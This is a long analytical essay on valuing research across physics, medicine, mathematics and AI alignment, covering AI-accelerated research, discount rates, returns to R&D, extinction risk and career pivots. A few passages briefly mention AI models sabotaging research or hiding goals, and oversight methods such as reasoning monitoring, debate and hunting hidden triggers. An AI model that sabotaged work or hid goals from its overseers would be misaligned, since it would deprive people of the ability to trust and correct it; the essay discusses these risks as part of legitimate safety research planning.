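If a mathematician solves an open problem in 2027 that other people would have solved in 2047, the proof arrives 20 years sooner. If an AI system would have solved it in 2029, the gain is only two years. For well-known, clearly stated problems, Bostrom's advice to leave them to more capable successors now looks much stronger than it did in 2014. Some leading mathematicians have acted on similar reasoning. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, loves being the first to solve hard problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). A week after the award, BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reported that he was leaving for OpenAI and considered AI safety the most important issue of our time.

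Many mathematicians seek conceptual understanding rather than solutions for their own sake. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including Tao. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they regard solving a problem as a tool for gaining conceptual understanding and a proxy for it. A famous solution used to be a sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified over many years until students could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors often set a problem mainly to develop the student's skills. The medallists fear that if companies produce true-or-false verdicts ever faster, nobody may do the slow work of connecting new ideas to old ones, and the process by which mathematicians teach one another may break down.

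OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper gives some support to this. According to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, it runs to 166 pages with little of the explanation mathematicians usually provide. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compared such proofs to being flown to the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

If the goal is understanding, an AI proof saves mathematicians the work of finding it but leaves them the work of digesting it and explaining it to others. If each of the 722 October manuscripts takes one person a month to digest and explain, together they add 60 research-years of work that nobody had to do before. Mathematicians who are good at explaining and simplifying become more valuable, and those whose main talent is being first become less valuable. A student would still gain from working on a problem that AI has already solved, although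 the result would no longer count as new.

This also limits Bostrom's argument. He values a discovery by how soon the world gets the information, but understanding exists in particular people, and each generation has to acquire it afresh. Proving a theorem earlier would not replace the work of a teacher who helps fifty students understand it. Häggström's reply still applies if understanding matters because it leads to better science, since AI may eventually understand and apply the mathematics better than people do. Only those who value human understanding for its own sake can say that people will always be needed, and they still have to explain why the public should pay for it.

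Some mathematicians also objected to the declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed that the field faces a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and what he found while trying later helped him understand polynomials. But he thinks mathematicians range from those who seek understanding to solve problems to those who solve problems to gain understanding, and he would not call either attitude wrong.

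In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters more than output, but pointed out that universities have spent decades rewarding papers and citations. He also questioned the assumption that AI will get better at proving theorems without getting better at the rest of mathematics. An AI that could explain its own proofs would compete with anyone planning a career interpreting them.

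### Alignment research before AI does most of it

People in AI alignment have drawn two opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty. Some say that most of the useful work will happen at "crunch time", the period shortly before or during the arrival of very powerful AI, when AI systems will do it far faster than people can. On this view, present work counts for little. The 2025 essay *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* traces this view to an assumption that human and AI research add up until there is enough. In the other model, people direct and judge the work of AI systems, and progress depends on human understanding multiplied by AI effort.

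Suppose AI systems later add the equivalent of 100,000 research-years to the 9,000 that people have put into alignment so far. In the additive model, one more research-year today raises the total from 109,000 to 109,001. In the multiplicative model, it raises human understanding by one part in 9,000, which makes the AI systems' contribution go further by the same proportion. That is worth about 11 research-years, or 111 if the AI systems contribute a million. As AI does more research, a person's work therefore matters less in the additive model and more in the multiplicative one.

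The multiplicative model fits the experience of one reader of the essay, who found language models useful only for questions whose answers the reader almost knew already and could check quickly. It also fits findings in physics, where agents calculate well and experts still have to choose the problems. But it holds only if humans remain the limiting factor. Another reader expected the need for expert supervisors to end soon, and thought the greater obstacle would be that developers can't safely use their most capable models for research, because they have no reliable way to detect sabotage or mistakes. Oversight methods, such as monitoring a model's reasoning or having models debate each other, would help with every research problem.

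The essay expressed doubt that anybody could say when such methods had made a model safe enough. Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from 99 per cent to 0.0001 per cent, and the essay argued that only fundamental research could narrow that range. The reader answered that a developer only needs to judge a particular model used in a particular way, and could compare two plans by asking whether its safety team was equally worried about both. That comparison is enough to choose between plans but doesn't show that either is acceptable, so it doesn't refute the essay's case for fundamental research.

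The two sides agree more about what to do now than their models suggest. The same reader listed three kinds of work worth doing before crunch time: work needed to use AI safely in research, problems that AI will not speed up much (such as policy and very conceptual questions), and problems that a few years of human effort could put into a form AI can handle. Doing other work now, such as a routine experiment that an agent could run next year for a few dollars, would bring results only slightly sooner.

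How long people have depends on how fast AI takes over research. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

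These figures cover AI research in general, which includes making models more capable. If AI doubled the speed of both alignment and capability research, the solution and the deadline would each arrive in half the time, and the chance of being ready would not change. That chance depends on which kind of research AI speeds up more. Agents do best where they can check the answer, and they can easily check whether a model scores higher on a test of ability, but not whether it has hidden goals. This is a reason to expect AI to speed up capability research more, which would make human alignment research done soon more valuable. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was worried enough about the overall pace to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

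A slowdown in AI development would also make slow, fundamental research more valuable now, because more of it would finish before the deadline. People who campaign for a pause often say that campaigning does more good than research. Since few of them expect a pause to last for ever, they too must assume that researchers will use the extra time well.

### A yearly discount on later research

Analysts can express these views about timing as a yearly discount, such as the 20 per cent that the Center for AI Safety used in its quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). At that rate, a research-year done eight years from now, roughly when a third-year undergraduate could finish a doctorate, is worth 0.8⁸, or 0.17, of one done today. One research-year today is therefore worth about six done then. At a discount of 30 per cent, which the Center also found plausible, it is worth about 17.

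The Center's main reason was that new subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first. One person can influence a field of three people far more than a field of 300. The Center supposed that if research on the inner workings of models had begun a year earlier, the subfield might now have 20 per cent more researchers.

Others think the most useful safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts, which will exist only later. Someone who considers research 20 per cent more valuable with each year of delay has an annual discount of −20 per cent. For them, a research-year eight years from now is worth 1.2⁸, or 4.3, research-years today. Moving from the first assumption to the second makes the later work 26 times as valuable relative to present work.

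That is enough to overturn many comparisons. With its discount of 20 per cent, the Center estimated these benefits for each million dollars spent:

| Programme | Mainly for | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine-learning conference | professionals | 29,000 |
| Safety workshop at the same conference | professionals | 3,300 |
| Competition to find hidden triggers in models | professionals | 390 |
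| Undergraduate research stipends | students | 340 |
| University student group | students | 140 |
| Atlas fellowship | younger students | 4.7 |

Students do most of their extra research years later than professionals do, so the undergraduate stipends rose to first place when the Center lowered its discount on later research far enough. The professional programmes always kept the same order relative to each other, because their benefits arrive at about the same time. A funder who treats the table as a ranking is therefore accepting a view about how much less later research is worth, perhaps without noticing.

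The formula for marginal value already includes part of the 20 per cent discount. If a field's accumulated research grows by 21 per cent a year, as the figures for dedicated alignment organisations imply, *s* falls by 17 per cent a year. An analyst who recalculates *s* for each future year and then applies the whole discount therefore counts the field's growth almost twice.

AI tools make each researcher more productive, which favours later work, but AI may also take over the research altogether, after which people would add little. Suppose that tools raise productivity by 20 per cent a year and that there is a 15 per cent chance each year of a complete takeover. Each year of work is then worth 0.85 × 1.2, or 1.02, times the year before, so there is almost no discount. If the yearly chance of a takeover is 35 per cent, the discount is 22 per cent, which is close to the Center's figure, though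 for quite different reasons.

When comparing fields, only the difference between their discounts matters. If AI is equally likely to take over research in physics and in alignment in any given year, the risk cancels out. But if each year of delay reduces the value of work by 20 per cent in alignment and only 5 per cent in physics, alignment's present advantage shrinks to about a quarter of its size for a student whose research would begin in eight years. A researcher who could start work in either field tomorrow can ignore most of that adjustment.

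## Putting physics, medicine and AI alignment on one scale of value

The returns curve and the timing of a result determine how much progress one more researcher adds. To compare fields, an analyst also needs *V*, the value of that progress, measured on a single scale that covers a new particle, a vaccine and a safer AI system.

### Weinberg's grades

Alvin Weinberg directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American centre for nuclear research. In *Criteria for scientific choice* (Weinberg, 1964; first published in 1963), he expected that science would eventually need more support than society could give, and that governments would then have to choose between fields as different as high-energy physics and oceanography.

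He proposed two sets of criteria. Internal criteria concern how well researchers do the science, including whether the field is ripe for progress and whether its people are competent. External criteria concern why anyone should do it at all. Technological merit is a field's usefulness for a technology that society wants. Scientific merit is how much the field helps and illuminates neighbouring sciences, and social merit is its relevance to human welfare and values. Weinberg gave the external criteria more weight because they correspond more directly to benefits for society. He then graded five fields:

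| Field | Ripeness and people | Scientific merit | Technological merit | Social merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Highest grades | A+ | Probably very high, through medicine | Very high |
| High-energy physics | Excellent | Poor | Almost none | Almost none, unless East and West built an accelerator together |
| Nuclear energy | Very ripe, good people | Good, but not essential to the case | Very high | Very high |
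| Behavioural sciences | Good people, no clear line of attack | Good | Not graded | Very high |
| Manned space flight | Competent people, ripeness unclear | Low | Not graded | Low |

Weinberg objected to high-energy physics only because it used so many resources. The money concerned him less than the brilliant people, who he thought could do more for humanity and for the rest of science elsewhere. Wei Dai made much the same argument about theoretical physics nearly fifty years later. Molecular biology already had enough money for research, so Weinberg wanted the government to pay for many more doctoral students and research fellows in the field.

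The grades don't measure how much one more researcher would add, since a field can deserve an A+ and already have nearly everyone it can use. They can also be biased. Weinberg gave top marks to nuclear energy, his own laboratory's subject, partly because he expected that within ten or fifteen years there would be reactors that could run for millions of years on the uranium and thorium left in the earth's crust. More than sixty years later, such reactors supply almost none of the world's energy.

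Victor Weisskopf, the director-general of the European particle physics laboratory CERN, accepted the three external criteria but rejected the grade given to his own field. In *Two Open Letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964), he argued that the structure of protons and neutrons cannot be remote from the rest of science, because all matter depends on them. High-energy physics might also help to explain the violent events that astronomers had just discovered at the centres of galaxies, which released far more energy than ordinary nuclear reactions could account for. Weisskopf agreed that the field had little technological merit, but he did not rule out that later generations would find uses for it.

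Weinberg replied that the question was how fast to push high-energy physics relative to its competitors. In 1926, the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up all of physical science, so there was good reason to develop quantum mechanics quickly. Except perhaps for cosmology, no science was similarly held up by a lack of results from high-energy physics. This argument about acceleration has lasted better than his grades. Anyone can ask who would use a result in string theory, or a method for supervising AI systems, and how soon they need it.

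### Money as the common unit

Economists usually measure benefits in money. It is hard to trace the benefits of a single discovery, because other people copy it, build on it and lose business to it. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid this difficulty by treating a whole economy's research as one project. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones of the growth equation.)

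Suppose that America stopped all research and development for a year and then carried on with the same projects in the same order. It would save a year's research spending, but every later rise in productivity would arrive a year late. A year of research therefore buys one year's growth in income, which lasts for ever:

benefit ÷ cost = (*g* ÷ *r*) ÷ *x*

Here *g* is the yearly growth of income per person, *r* is the rate at which the analyst discounts future income, and *x* is research spending as a share of national income. Dividing *g* by *r* gives the present value of all the later gains, and dividing that by *x* gives the benefit per dollar of research. With a *g* of 1.8 per cent, an *r* of 5 per cent and an *x* of 2.7 per cent, each dollar of research produces benefits worth $13.30.

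The calculation includes failed projects, because total spending includes them, and it subtracts rivals' losses from imitators' gains. But it compares a full year of research with none, so it gives an average return, in which the first and last dollars count equally.

Jones and Summers's own corrections change the figure considerably. If the benefits of research take 20 years to arrive, the ratio falls to 4.9. If new ideas are useful only once companies have built them into new machines, and the cost of those machines counts too, it falls to between 4 and 5.3. Correcting official inflation figures, which tend to miss improvements in products, could raise the ratio to between 18 and 22. The discount rate matters even more. The ratio is 67 at 1 per cent and 9.5 at 7 per cent. Jones and Summers regard about $5 per dollar as a conservative estimate, and think that $10 or even $20 is plausible.

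Finding the marginal return requires a returns curve, and they used the growth equation. The average return must then be multiplied by this factor:

λ ÷ (1 + (λ − φ) × *g* ÷ *r*)

The top line accounts for crowding, and the bottom line accounts for the effect on later researchers, including depletion. With Charles Jones's values (λ = 1 and φ = −2), the factor is 0.48 and the return falls from 13.3 to 6.4. The combinations that Jones and Summers tried gave marginal returns between 3.7 and 11.4.

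They also suggest why the marginal return might be close to the average. At one prominent venture-capital firm, the partners' first scores for new companies hardly predicted how well those companies would do. If research funders are equally bad at predicting success, the projects they turn down should be about as good as the ones they accept. This argument is good for similar projects within a field but much weaker for a choice between fields, because one field may offer lower returns for a known reason, such as decades of earlier work on the same questions.

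Medicine fits this scale badly because much of its benefit is longer life, which national income hardly measures. About 30 per cent of American research spending goes to health. If none of that contributed to measured growth, the return on all other research would be 19 instead of 13.3. Alternatively, Jones and Summers add the value of longer life to income, which raises the overall return to between 16 and 32.

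They also cite an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that longer lives have added more to Americans' welfare each year than the growth in everything they buy. If medical research caused all of the gain from longer lives and other research caused all of the growth in consumption, a dollar of medical research would do at least 2.3 times as much good as a dollar of other research. This gives medical research too much credit, because clean water and anti-smoking campaigns also lengthened lives, although both relied on research.

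### From money to welfare

An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so a funder who could also give money to the poor needs to measure welfare. Davidson adapted the calculation to do this by assuming that welfare rises with the logarithm of income. A 10 per cent rise in income is then worth the same to everyone, and about as much as a 1 per cent rise for each of ten people.

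His toy example starts with an extra $20 billion for research:

- The world spends about $2 trillion a year on research, so this adds 1 per cent for one year.
- Productivity grows by 1.01 per cent that year instead of 1 per cent, which leaves everyone 0.01 per cent richer afterwards.
- Over 50 years, 8 billion people receive that gain, which is worth as much as a 10 per cent rise in income for 400 million people for one year.

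The same $20 billion would also pay for a gift of $50 to each of 400 million people who live on $500 a year. That raises their incomes by 10 per cent for a year, so in the toy example research and cash do equal good. Davidson then made it more realistic:

| Correction | Effect on the value of research |
|---|---|
| Some people may never benefit from new technology | × 0.7 |
| Research deserves only part of the credit for productivity growth | × 0.4 |
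| Higher productivity also leads to more machines | × 1.5 |
| Benefits last longer than 50 years, and population grows | Increase |
| Ideas become harder to find, and researchers duplicate work | Decrease |
| All corrections together | × 0.45 |

Davidson calls the 0.7 arbitrary, and the 0.4 is also a judgement. After the corrections, about $110 of research does as much good as raising one person's income by 10 per cent for a year. Giving $110 to someone on $50,000 a year raises their income by only 0.22 per cent, so spending it on research does about 45 times as much good. On a scale where cash for that person scores 1, cash for someone on $500 a year scores 100, and Open Philanthropy's bar for grants in global health and wellbeing was 1,000.

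A research project therefore had to be about 22 times as good as average extra research to meet the bar. Davidson thought some projects might be that good, such as research on the problems of the very poor. He also estimated, very roughly, that research in 1800 was worth more than 100 times as much as research today, largely because so few people were doing it. His figure for the present implies that a research-year costing $110,000 does as much good, on average, as raising 1,000 people's incomes by 10 per cent for a year.

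The estimate leaves out technologies that would break with past patterns of growth, such as AI that can do research by itself. If research today brings such a technology sooner, the value of that research could be more than 100 times higher. Open Philanthropy thought, however, that in this case money would be better spent on reducing the technology's risks than on hastening it. If research today doesn't change when the technology arrives, it is worth less than Davidson estimated, because the much larger amount of later research would have found many of the same ideas.

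### A price for particle physics

These figures are averages over all kinds of research, and physics may be far from the average. Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016), in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, put a price on one large physics project, the accelerator at CERN where physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. They estimated that it would cost €13.5 billion between 1993 and 2025 and produce benefits worth €16.4 billion:

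| Benefit | € billion | Main basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5.5 | About 12 per cent higher pay, over 40 years, for 36,800 students and young researchers |
| Technology | 5.3 | Free software, and suppliers' extra profits from other customers |
| Knowledge for its own sake | 3.2 | A survey of what people would pay |
| Visits, news and websites | 2.1 | Travel costs and the value of people's time |
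| Scientific papers | 0.3 | Later papers and citations by other scientists |

They estimated about a 90 per cent chance that the benefits would exceed the costs. *Projecting the socio-economic impact of a big science center* (Bastianin, Del Bo and colleagues, 2023) estimated a 94 per cent chance for a planned upgrade of the machine.

Training and technology make up about two-thirds of the benefits. Both are by-products that another demanding project might have produced, and the technology benefits don't extend to string theorists, who don't order equipment such as magnets. The estimate for training depends mainly on how much 384 current and former students thought their time at the collider had added to their pay, and some of them would probably have earned well anyway.

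To value the knowledge itself, Florio and colleagues surveyed 1,027 university students in Italy, Spain, France and Britain. The students could offer nothing, 50 cents, €1 or €2 a year for 30 years, and 73 per cent offered something. Florio and colleagues applied the answers only to graduates and assumed that everyone else would pay nothing. That assumption and the €2 ceiling lower the estimate, but people may promise more in a survey than they would pay. *Willingness to pay for basic research* (Catalano, Florio and Giffoni, 2016) describes the average offer as small compared with what people say they would pay for environmental and cultural goods. Yet without the €3.2 billion that these offers add, the benefits would fall to €13.2 billion, slightly less than the cost.

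Florio and colleagues set the value of all future uses of the collider's discoveries at zero, because nobody could estimate it. Their ratio of benefits to costs, 1.2, is therefore not comparable with Jones and Summers's 13.3, which comes largely from later uses of research.

The study is almost useless for valuing one more physicist because it also assumes that a paper by the collider's scientists is worth what it cost in salaries, and then leaves out both the papers and the salaries. As *The Social Value of Dark Energy* (2023) points out, this method assumes that scientific work has no social value beyond its cost. If every physicist at the collider had been twice as productive on the same pay, the method would still have valued their own papers at no more than their salaries.

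### Knowledge for its own sake

A survey measures what people would pay for knowledge, given what they already know about it. Weisskopf thought knowledge could be worth much more than that. He wrote that relativity was of little use to most scientists outside high-energy physics, but that its insight into space and time would have justified even more effort than the world was then spending on high-energy physics. When physicists discovered that some processes differ from their mirror images, the practical consequences for other sciences were small, but the discovery changed their whole view of symmetry.

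On this view, understanding the world is one of the things that make a long and prosperous life worth having, and a scale that counts only health and income leaves it out. Knowledge also lasts, and sharing it doesn't use it up. People have used calculus since the seventeenth century. A small benefit to each of billions of people, including those not yet born, can be very large in total. Anyone who counts future people when valuing the prevention of extinction should also count them when valuing knowledge.

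Weinberg was enchanted by the new symmetry principles, but thought he would find it at least as satisfying to learn which protein in the brain stores memories, or what makes cells develop into different types. The value of understanding is therefore a reason to support science in general, and a reason to prefer physics only if its answers are more satisfying than those of other fields.

The value of a research-year also depends on how much sooner it brings the knowledge. Suppose a billion people would each pay €2 a year to have a deeper theory of matter, so that each year without it costs €2 billion. In a field of 7,000 theorists, one more research-year would bring the theory forward by about a 7,000th of a year, which is worth €290,000. That would justify a €60,000 salary if the field had slightly more than a one-in-five chance of finding the theory. Even if success were certain, the research-year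 would score only about 5 on Davidson's scale, compared with 45 for average research. Someone who thinks the amount people would pay understates the value of knowledge tenfold would rate the two about equally.

### The risk of extinction

Much of the case for AI alignment rests on preventing something that has never happened, so past growth or wages can't supply its value. Analysts use a different formula:

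value = fall in the probability of extinction × number of people affected

Suppose that 1,000 research-years of alignment work would lower the probability of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Each research-year would then lower it by one in a million on average, which is an expected 8,000 lives saved among the 8 billion people now alive.

This depends on how large the risk was to begin with, and forecasters disagree widely. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 170 people, half of them specialists and half "superforecasters" with a good record of predicting near-term events. They spent dozens of hours debating and revising their forecasts. The specialists' forecasts still implied a yearly risk of extinction from engineered viruses 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did, according to Clancy (2024) in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of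 Technological Risks*. The experts' estimates for AI mentioned earlier range from 0.0001 per cent to 99 per cent, a factor of nearly a million.

If research removes the same share of the risk whatever its size, the number of lives saved falls in proportion to the risk. Counting future people has an equally large effect, even if they bring the total to only 100 times the present population:

| People counted | Expected lives saved, higher risk estimate | Expected lives saved, risk 140 times lower |
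|---|---|---|
| 8 billion alive now | 8,000 | 57 |
| 800 billion, including future people | 800,000 | 5,700 |

Whether to count future people is a moral question. Some philosophers hold that people who never exist lose nothing, so extinction is bad mainly for those who die in it. Others think a good life matters equally whenever it takes place, and that preventing nearly all future lives would be far worse than the deaths themselves. Over long periods, discounting future lives amounts to ignoring them. At a rate of 0.47 per cent a year, far lower than most governments use, a life 10,000 years from now counts for less than a billionth of a billionth of a life today. Uncertainty about the future justifies some discount, but critics doubt that it justifies a constant annual rate for thousands of years.

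An exchange rate between income and life connects this scale to Davidson's. Clancy, a researcher at the same grant-maker, values a year of healthy life the same as raising 200 people's incomes by 1 per cent for a year. At that rate, an average research-year costing $110,000 is worth 50 healthy years, or slightly more than one life with 40 years left. A research-year of alignment work at the same cost would do as much good if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in 6 billion, even counting only people alive now.

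That threshold is so low that alignment often ranks higher on this scale even when future people are not counted. But nobody can measure a one-in-6-billion change in the risk, or even be sure that the research lowers it rather than raises it.

### When faster research does harm

Clancy asked whether speeding up science as a whole does more good than harm, given that people might misuse biotechnology. He assumed that small groups will eventually be able to make viruses far deadlier than natural ones, which would begin a "time of perils" with a higher death rate for everyone. An extra year of science brings its benefits sooner, but it also starts the time of perils a year earlier.

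He illustrated this with a parent who cares about one child and one grandchild, whose lives are each worth *U*. The earlier danger exposes the child to an extra year of risk *d*. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, so the expected loss is 2*dU*. The extra science improves the grandchild's life by about 0.13 per cent through higher income and 0.26 per cent through better health, or 0.39 per cent in total. The parent should therefore want the science if *d* is less than half of that, about 0.2 per cent a year.

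The full model covers the whole world's population and assumes that science takes 74 years, on average, to affect people's lives. Its results are on Davidson's scale, on which a dollar for someone earning $50,000 counts as 1:

| Forecast | Extra deaths per year, share of population | Value of the average dollar spent on science |
|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 0 | 331 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 |
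| Specialists | 0.0385% | 239 |
| Break-even | 0.1545% | 0 |

In this simple version, health matters much more than income, partly because the effects of a small slowdown in medical progress on population growth compound indefinitely. Clancy's preferred version gives a value of about 70. In both versions, the benefits of science outweigh even the extra deaths that the specialists forecast, provided civilisation survives.

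The possibility of extinction can reverse that result. In one version of the model, using the specialists' forecasts, someone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want science to go faster. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth enormously more than that to reach the same conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, partly because people who already feared a danger may be more likely to become specialists in it. Only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity. He also thinks the dangerous methods may arrive whatever happens to scientific institutions, and that faster science might produce defences sooner.

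A student or funder can avoid the most dangerous research without slowing science as a whole. Davidson gives the example of experiments that make pathogens deadlier or more contagious, which could do far more harm than good even if medical research in general is very beneficial. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that any separation of useful from harmful techniques would probably break down within a decade. Clancy replies that a few years of separation could be valuable if AI is about to transform society. High-energy physics does well by the standard of avoiding harm because its theories have no foreseeable use, and so no foreseeable misuse. It did badly by Weinberg's standard for the same reason.

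Some people who worry about AI have similar doubts about alignment research. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally killed babies. If researchers fix obvious failures like this but miss a deeper one that appears only in more powerful systems, they may remove the main obstacle to selling something dangerous. A company may also accept more risk than is good for the world, because it would bear only a small part of any loss.

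Suppose a company won't release a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe but will release it if the chance is 5 per cent. Research that reduces the chance from 20 to 5 per cent then raises the world's risk from zero to 5 per cent, because the system is released. If the company or a rival would have released the system anyway, the same research lowers the risk from 20 per cent to 5. Leaving aside the benefits of the system, the research does more harm than good only if the probability that the release depends on it is above 75 per cent.

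That probability depends on the kind of failure. If harm falls steadily as systems come closer to doing what people want, almost any alignment research helps. But if systems are either safe or catastrophic, and making them safe is very hard, a modest amount of research could encourage a release while hardly reducing the danger. The topic also matters. Companies have good commercial reasons to stop their chatbots insulting customers, so an outsider working on that adds little. They have less reason to pay for theory about much more powerful systems, so an outsider's work there is more likely to add something, and it usually has less influence on what companies release next.

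### Comparisons that do not need precise returns

The economist Manuel Trajtenberg doubts that anyone can measure marginal returns to research precisely. In *The Economics of Science at a Turning Point*, the concluding chapter of a recent National Bureau of Economic Research volume, he observes that estimates still vary enormously after decades of refinement. The benefits of research are unpredictable, build on one another, and depend on education, infrastructure and private investment. Trying to isolate the return to one more dollar, he writes, "risks imposing a precision that the underlying process does not support". He also fears a backlash against science if its supporters promise exact payoffs that never come.

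Reasonable changes in the assumptions moved the estimates for whole economies by a factor of five and those for extinction by a factor of thousands, which supports Trajtenberg's view. But he doesn't think measurement is futile. He wants economists to study how different kinds of research produce benefits, and under what conditions.

Some comparisons need very little precision. Someone choosing between research on malaria and research on tuberculosis can measure both in healthy years, so an error in the value of a healthy year cancels out. The discount rate nearly cancels too if the treatments would take equally long to arrive.

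Physics and alignment have no common unit of that kind, but the break-even ratio can still help someone choose between them. In the earlier example, a person would do equal good in either field if a doubling of work in physics were worth 25 times as much as a doubling in alignment. Suppose someone's best guess is that the two doublings are worth the same, but this could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The doubling in physics would then be worth at most 10 times as much, which is less than 25, so alignment is the better choice. If the break-even ratio were 3, the same guess would not settle which field is better.

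Researchers can also answer Weinberg's question about urgency without setting a price. A biologist can find out whether doctors would use a result at once, and an alignment researcher can ask which decision a result would inform and when someone will make it. When it is unclear whether alignment research would do good or harm, it is useful to ask whether an AI company would release its next system sooner because of the research, and what would make that system dangerous. A more precise estimate of the size of the effect would help little.

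## The individual: ability, changing fields and being replaced

The last two factors in the formula, relative productivity (*q*) and the share of the work that nobody else would have done (*c*), depend on the person. Most people who compare two fields have worked in at most one of them, so they have to guess *q* from their record elsewhere. A person's record doesn't show *c*, because *c* depends on who else applied and on what the field is short of.

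### How much impact a researcher loses by moving

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, who studied races between structural biologists, also worked with colleagues on *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), a study in Nature of 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents. For each paper, they measured how far the author had moved by comparing the journals in its reference list with those the author had cited in recent work. The distance is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if the new references share no journal with the old ones.

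Among the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4 per cent were in the 5 per cent most cited for their field and year, compared with 2.2 per cent of those furthest from it. Patents followed the same pattern. The penalty for moving away from earlier work appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades.

Some people change topic because their old one is going badly, and their later work might do poorly even if moving did no harm. The COVID-19 pandemic was a better test because it drew in researchers from many fields for reasons unrelated to how their own work was going. Papers on COVID-19 attracted far more citations than other papers, but the pivot penalty persisted among them. Someone who moves a long way to a topic in high demand may therefore gain overall, though less than someone who was already close to it. By the formula, if *s* × *V* is 25 times higher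 in the new field and *q* falls by a factor of 3.4, as the chance of a highly cited paper did, the researcher still does about seven times as much good.

Citations are an imperfect guide to *q*. A newcomer has no reputation and few contacts in the new field, so good work may go unread, and a paper that falls between two fields may have no natural audience. Some of the resulting loss of citations is a real loss, since research that nobody reads does little good, but some of it only reflects who gets the credit. The penalty should also shrink with time. Distance is measured from recent work, so an author who stays in the new field soon no longer counts as having moved.

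The average *q* therefore depends on how long the person expects to work. Suppose a physicist's *q* in alignment is 0.4 for the first two years, 0.8 for the next two and 1.2 after that. Over ten years, the average is 0.96. If AI takes over the research after five years, the average is 0.72.

People who move before specialising seem to lose much less. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, examined 171,347 applications for doctoral places at one large American university. In 38.5 per cent of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject. The average move lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15 per cent, about as much as an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower would. At any given time, movers who enrolled were about 11 per cent less likely to graduate than classmates who had stayed in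 their subject. They published as many papers and received as many citations, but were no more likely to produce exceptional work.

The university had already turned away the movers it thought weakest, so these results may be too favourable. The most common of the most distant moves was from physics to astronomy, which requires a physicist to learn much less than a move to machine learning would.

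MATS, a training programme that places aspiring AI safety researchers with established mentors, uses a rule of thumb for the same problem. According to its *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, MATS multiplied applicants' scores for research skills in 2026 by 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for experience in an adjacent area and 0.6 for distant experience. These multipliers are assumptions, and the gap in Hill's data is larger, with the most distant papers succeeding 0.3 times as often as the closest. A person making a long move might reasonably assume they will have 0.3 to 0.6 of their present *q* for the first year or two.

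### What it takes to make an established scientist move

Established scientists behave as if they would want a lot of funding in return for changing direction. In *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied calls for proposals in which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. He looked at which scientists applied and how close each topic was to their earlier papers, and inferred how much funding they would want to make the change. In his summary, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), he estimates that they would want roughly $4 million in expected funding to change direction by 30 per cent. Changes of that size are common in his data, but the sum is more than the NIH awards under any of its usual grants.

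Familiarity with the topic influenced scientists' decisions to apply for targeted grants much more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary by the American Economic Association, reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to the topic raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. Scientists who won the grants published more on the intended topic, but the effect faded after four to five years. A funder who treats such a grant as having redirected a whole career will therefore overestimate its value.

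The $4 million measures scientists' reluctance to change subject, and it can't be converted directly into a fall in *q* because it reflects reputational risk and a preference for their own subject as well as lost productivity. Most of the money would go on research that has some value of its own, and Myers found that targeted calls may more than repay their extra cost because more productive scientists apply for them. The scientists he studied ran biomedical laboratories, with staff and equipment chosen for particular work. A theorist who needs only a computer could probably move for much less, and a student for even less.

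### Physicists in alignment research

The pivot penalty is an average over all of science, and some people think physicists who move into AI alignment are an exception. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the field should recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc.

He assumed, without defending it at length, that most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones that matter most, and he explained this as a selection effect. A newcomer with a short grant might take on a hard question, such as how to find out what a model knows but does not report, see after a few months that she has made no progress, and leave for policy work. Another newcomer with a similar grant might choose something easier, have small results to show, and get more funding. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with people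 working on easy problems, whether or not that work is useful.

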